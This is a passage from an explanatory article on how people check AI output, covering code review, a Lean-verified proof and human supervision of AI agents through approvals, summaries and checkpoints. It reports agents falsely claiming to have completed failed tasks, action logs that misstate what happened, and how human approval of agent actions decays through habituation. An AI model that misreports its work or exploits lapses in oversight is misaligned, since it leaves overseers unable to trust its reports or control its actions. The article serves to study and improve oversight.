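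In their example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Some mathematical problems are similar, in that finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. Checking the route can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because even if the line crosses a wall, there may be another way through.

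By contrast, software might label a hotel review as fake and highlight the words that most influenced its decision. A reader can see that "amazing" and "luxury" influenced the decision, but honest guests use those words too. If the highlighted words match what the reader already suspects, the explanation may only make the reader more confident.

Fok and Weld tested the idea on 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone, because people's accuracy can also rise when an explanation merely persuades them to follow an AI that is better at the task. By their classification, the explanation let people verify the answer in five of the results, and in all five the team did better than either member. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the team did better, but people did just as well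 when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern may be so neat partly because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out. The tasks also differed in other ways. Trivia questions and mazes have clear answers, but several of the failures involved predicting whether someone would commit another crime, which no explanation could let a reader verify on the spot.

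### Source links and highlighted passages

By this argument, a link to a source should help, because the reader can open the source and compare. Si and colleagues tested something close to this by showing another group both the ten passages and ChatGPT's explanation, which cited them. This group followed wrong explanations significantly less often than people who saw the explanation alone, but was no more accurate overall than people who had only the passages.

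This result is weaker than one might expect from the argument, but checking was not easy in this experiment. The ten passages came to nearly 1,900 words per claim, and each claim depended on at least two separate sentences. For almost a fifth of the claims, the passages didn't contain all the necessary evidence. Following a line through a maze takes much less effort. A link that opens the relevant paragraph of a court decision should therefore help more than one that opens a 40-page document. But it won't help a lawyer who doesn't click on it, and links may make an answer look as if somebody has already checked it.

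The evidence on highlighting is less encouraging. Five of the 29 results involved highlighted text, in tasks such as spotting fake reviews, abusive comments and fraud. In four of them, highlights did not help people and AI do better together than either did alone. In the fifth they did, but showing the AI's answer and confidence worked just as well.

These highlights marked the words that had influenced the AI. Software could instead mark the passages where a model's confidence is lowest. Such marks could direct a reader with little time to the places where errors are most likely, though they wouldn't show whether a passage is right. They might also make errors elsewhere harder to catch, as software marks on mammograms seem to have done for breast screening readers. For example, a citation to an invented case would stay unmarked if the model's confidence in it was high.

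### Reviewing code

A programmer who reviews code written by a language model can both read it and run it. Automated tests compare what the program does with what it should do, and can repeat the comparison thousands of times with almost no effort. But they cover only the situations that somebody thought to test, which is why testing missed the fault in Northampton County's voting machines.

Tests also lose much of their independence if the model that wrote the code also writes them. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over $50, and the model writes code that also gives free delivery on orders of exactly $50. If the model has misunderstood the rule, it may write a test that expects the same result, and the code will pass. Only someone who knows what the shop wanted can find the mistake.

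A model can also write code faster than people can read it. In an invented example, a team writes 1,000 lines a week containing five defects, and a reviewer who reads all of it catches three, so two get through. With AI, the team produces 3,000 lines a week with defects just as common, but the reviewer has no more time. If they still read 1,000 lines carefully, they catch three of the 15 defects and 12 get through. To keep that number at two, the AI's code would need a sixth as many defects per line.

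The reviewer could instead read everything three times as fast, but would probably miss more errors, as the hurried luggage screeners did. Scientific American lists software outages, dismissed appeals and fired journalists among the consequences of misplaced trust in AI.

### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians have a much stronger way to check the logical part of the work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. This limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution.

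Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

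Nobody has to read a proof written in Lean to find out whether it is valid, because a small core program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that this is just one computer checking another. A language model works with statistical patterns, while the kernel applies its rules literally, so it rejects a step that only sounds convincing. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written separate versions in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

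The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) People and programs divided the work as follows:

| Question | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Does the code compile without errors? | Dozens of people, who all obtained the same proof file |
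| Does every step follow from the axioms? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |
| Is the theorem it proves the same as the one stated in Mathlib? | Two comparison programs |
| Does the statement in Mathlib mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who read it |

Only people can answer the last question, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, including a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone had written the Riemann hypothesis so that it covered only zeros at heights between 0 and 10 above the horizontal axis. The lowest non-trivial zero above the axis is at a height of about 14, so the statement would be true only because it covered no zeros. Lean would accept a proof of it, but that proof would establish nothing about the actual hypothesis.

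Checking the statement was a far smaller task than reading the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had written it to suit the proof. The checkers also had evidence that the definitions behind it were right. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes the project that added the zeta function to Mathlib, along with proofs of known facts about it, such as its exact value at 2. Those proofs would probably have failed if the definition had been wrong.

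The checking convinced most of the specialists who took part, but not everyone accepts it as a substitute for human judgement. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no person understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak, since human referees make mistakes too, and an error here would have to get past several separately written checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

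The objection about understanding is harder to answer. Mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use on other problems, and Lean's confirmation that a proof is correct doesn't teach them any. Alpöge acknowledges that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. He expects mathematicians will be able to simplify it greatly, and plans to write a proper account and give talks about it.

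## Supervising AI agents: reviewing many steps and approving actions

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by clicking through websites, editing files or running commands. It may take dozens of steps to finish a task such as booking a holiday. No program can check all of these steps the way Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof. The person who gave the agent the task can watch the steps, approve them one at a time, or read the record afterwards.

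Small chances of error add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all ten steps of a task right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, a 50-step task still goes wrong about 40% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can keep an early error and reuse it in several later steps. An agent that picks the wrong weekend in step three will then compare flights and hotels for that weekend, and each of those steps will look fine.

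An agent's final answer may not reveal a failure either. *CURA* (2026) examines an agent that fully solved about four in five desktop tasks. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming it had completed the task. If all its successful runs ended that way too, reading the claim would raise a user's estimate of success only from 80% to about 82%. The record of steps can also be wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a small study of how people monitor agents, reports that an AI travel agent's action list recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July.

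### Three studies of long records

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent and the participant together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 when collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also used the prices for people who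 live outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants found the records long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a "citation" summary explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants in the second study, eight of whom had been in the first, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct.

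| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart step labeled "found ticket price" looks just as reasonable if the agent found the price for the wrong day.

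For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the answer contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

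| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

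The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not improve the detection rate. Accuracy differed because participants raised two false alarms with the original display and none with the new one.

The new display also made people's confidence less useful for finding errors. With the original, people were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a manager could have found some of the errors by rechecking the least confident approvals. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both, so this would have worked no better than rechecking at random. These figures come from only 11 missed errors per display, and the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero.

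The green ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own record, so participants saw a tick even when the record wrongly listed a requirement as met. The checklist looked like an independent check but repeated the agent's mistakes. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

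### Why confidence is a poor measure of checking

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people who missed errors in a different kind of task were often highly confident. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

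After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed more defects in the second half (51% compared with 28%), but they were still almost as confident when they failed. Beginners fixed fewer defects than advanced programmers but were not correspondingly less confident.

People probably felt confident because they had checked something. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests, but in 23 of those, the extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

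Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and fixed it in 26 of them. In five of the other nine they failed to see what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. They fixed two of the 36 cases in which they produced no such evidence. An organisation that asks its checkers how sure they are, or counts how many tests they run, would not learn whether they had produced evidence of the defect.

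Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. As with the voters in Ann Arbor, finding the error must have caused some of the extra time. People also rated their checking as more thorough when they had fixed the defect (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49), so asking what they checked may be more useful than asking how sure they are.

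### What a 97% approval rate means

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic published both to explain why it was letting software approve most actions instead, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human approval.

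Research on repeated warnings would lead us to expect a high approval rate whether or not the actions were safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found people pay less attention to warnings they see often (*habituation*). Most requests from a coding agent are harmless, so clicking "approve" nearly always turns out well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that another AI company, Perplexity, also considers approval fatigue a core weakness.

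Even a careful user would approve most requests, so the approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may keep approving because they are tired or need to get on with their work, so a long run of approvals doesn't prove that they trust the agent.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

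Habituation would produce this drop. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others. They also worked in a test environment, where a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them, and people may be more careful with their own files.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their d′ is unknown. If they refused them 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse any command, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5. That would mean the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and needed very strong evidence before refusing one. This is a rough guess, since users also refuse harmless commands that they don't want.

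Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look at plans more carefully than at single commands. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a plan involved 16 separate choices and users objected to each 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans even if they paid no more attention to each choice than to a single command.

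The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have stopped from appearing. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, so users had none to examine.

### Telling trust from habit

A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. These reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions early on and 36.8% later, while putting less effort into their comments. Over the same period, they became less likely to approve code written by people, and the size of the submissions didn't change. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than well-founded trust alone. But reviewers might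 also have learned what an agent does well and stopped commenting on it. Ruling this out would require counting the defects in the code they approved.

Employers can learn little about how developers handle an agent's permission requests by asking how carefully they review its code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more cautious. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). This may be because they use agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used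 them.

Several kinds of data would show whether people are checking:

- *Seeded errors.* Analysts also need to count how often the same people refuse harmless requests.
- *A second look at approved actions.* Experts could examine a random sample of approvals and count how many the user should have refused.
- *Refusals by type of action.* Someone who reads the requests should refuse a command that deletes a database more often than one that lists files.
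- *Time before clicking.* Nobody can read a long command in half a second, though a slow click may only mean that the user was away from the desk.

The order of events matters too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after the agent had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is only a hint that a single success may be enough to make people relax again. An average over a whole day would not show such changes.

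### Fewer requests, plans and checkpoints

If people stop reading requests because there are too many, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation before actions with serious consequences and checking low-risk ones afterwards. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of which can't be undone, and one of those ten is dangerous. Asking only about the ten, instead of all 200, raises the share of dangerous requests from one in 200 to one in ten, which should reduce both habituation and the prevalence effect.

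Asking users to approve fewer actions won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The wording of the requests may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that human review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of these, the agent had permission to act without asking, and in 31 the user approved a request that gave too little information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in the file. A request that read "this will permanently delete 400 photos" would let the user compare the action with what they wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone. Asking less often also depends on the software sorting actions correctly, because users won't see a dangerous action that it has labelled harmless.

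Another option is to have people approve a plan first. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the supervision used plans, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping such an action once they could see it. Plans also can't cover choices nobody has foreseen. For example, the aquarium's discount for residents came up only when the agent reached the ticket page.

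Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints, at which the agent pauses and asks whether its work so far is right. In their first study, people who found a wrong result usually searched the record from the beginning until they came to the first mistake. The agent then had to redo the work from that step on. If a 12-step task goes wrong at step two and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 11 steps. If the user catches the mistake at a checkpoint after step four, the agent redoes only three.

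The researchers chose the checkpoints with a formula that weighs the time people spend confirming correct work against the expected time to find and redo a mistake. They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, saved almost no time when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Participants preferred checkpoints to a single check at the end by 39 to 7.

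This experiment measured time but not how many errors people missed. Six of the seven tasks each person saw contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. With a more reliable agent, people would find nothing wrong at most checkpoints and might start clicking through them, as they do with permission requests.

### Stated assumptions and checks on outcomes

A list of an agent's assumptions directs people to choices they might otherwise miss, such as the aquarium's resident prices. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked these lists, and some found errors with them. But the third study found no improvement in error detection, and the researchers had written the lists themselves. An agent can't list an assumption it fails to identify. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) offers a way to test whether separate monitoring software can find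 the choices an agent didn't report and provide evidence that the user can check.

Such software needs testing for false alarms as well as misses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. The models always had the evidence they needed to spot the errors, and they caught at least 99% of them. But some models rejected correct recommendations more often when the accompanying account included claims of more checking. The worst model rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. People in the Magentic-UI studies tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting an answer because the process looked reasonable.

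Checking the outcome avoids most of the reading. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant believed a record showing that the agent had put three items in the cart. Opening the cart would have shown that it held only two. The charge and refund test also doesn't require anyone to follow how the agent wrote the code. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues support such targeted checks, although participants who thought of a good test may also have been better programmers.

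An outcome check requires the person to know what the right outcome looks like. Someone who asks an agent how much an annual pass would save doesn't know the answer, so they have to look up the prices or rely on the record. People may also change what they want as they see results. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided five was enough.

Some actions also leave no trace in the result. As Wu and colleagues point out, an agent can read a file of passwords while fixing a program, and the finished program will look the same as if it hadn't. To find this out, someone has to check a record of the agent's actions. Only 41 of the 203 developers in their survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.
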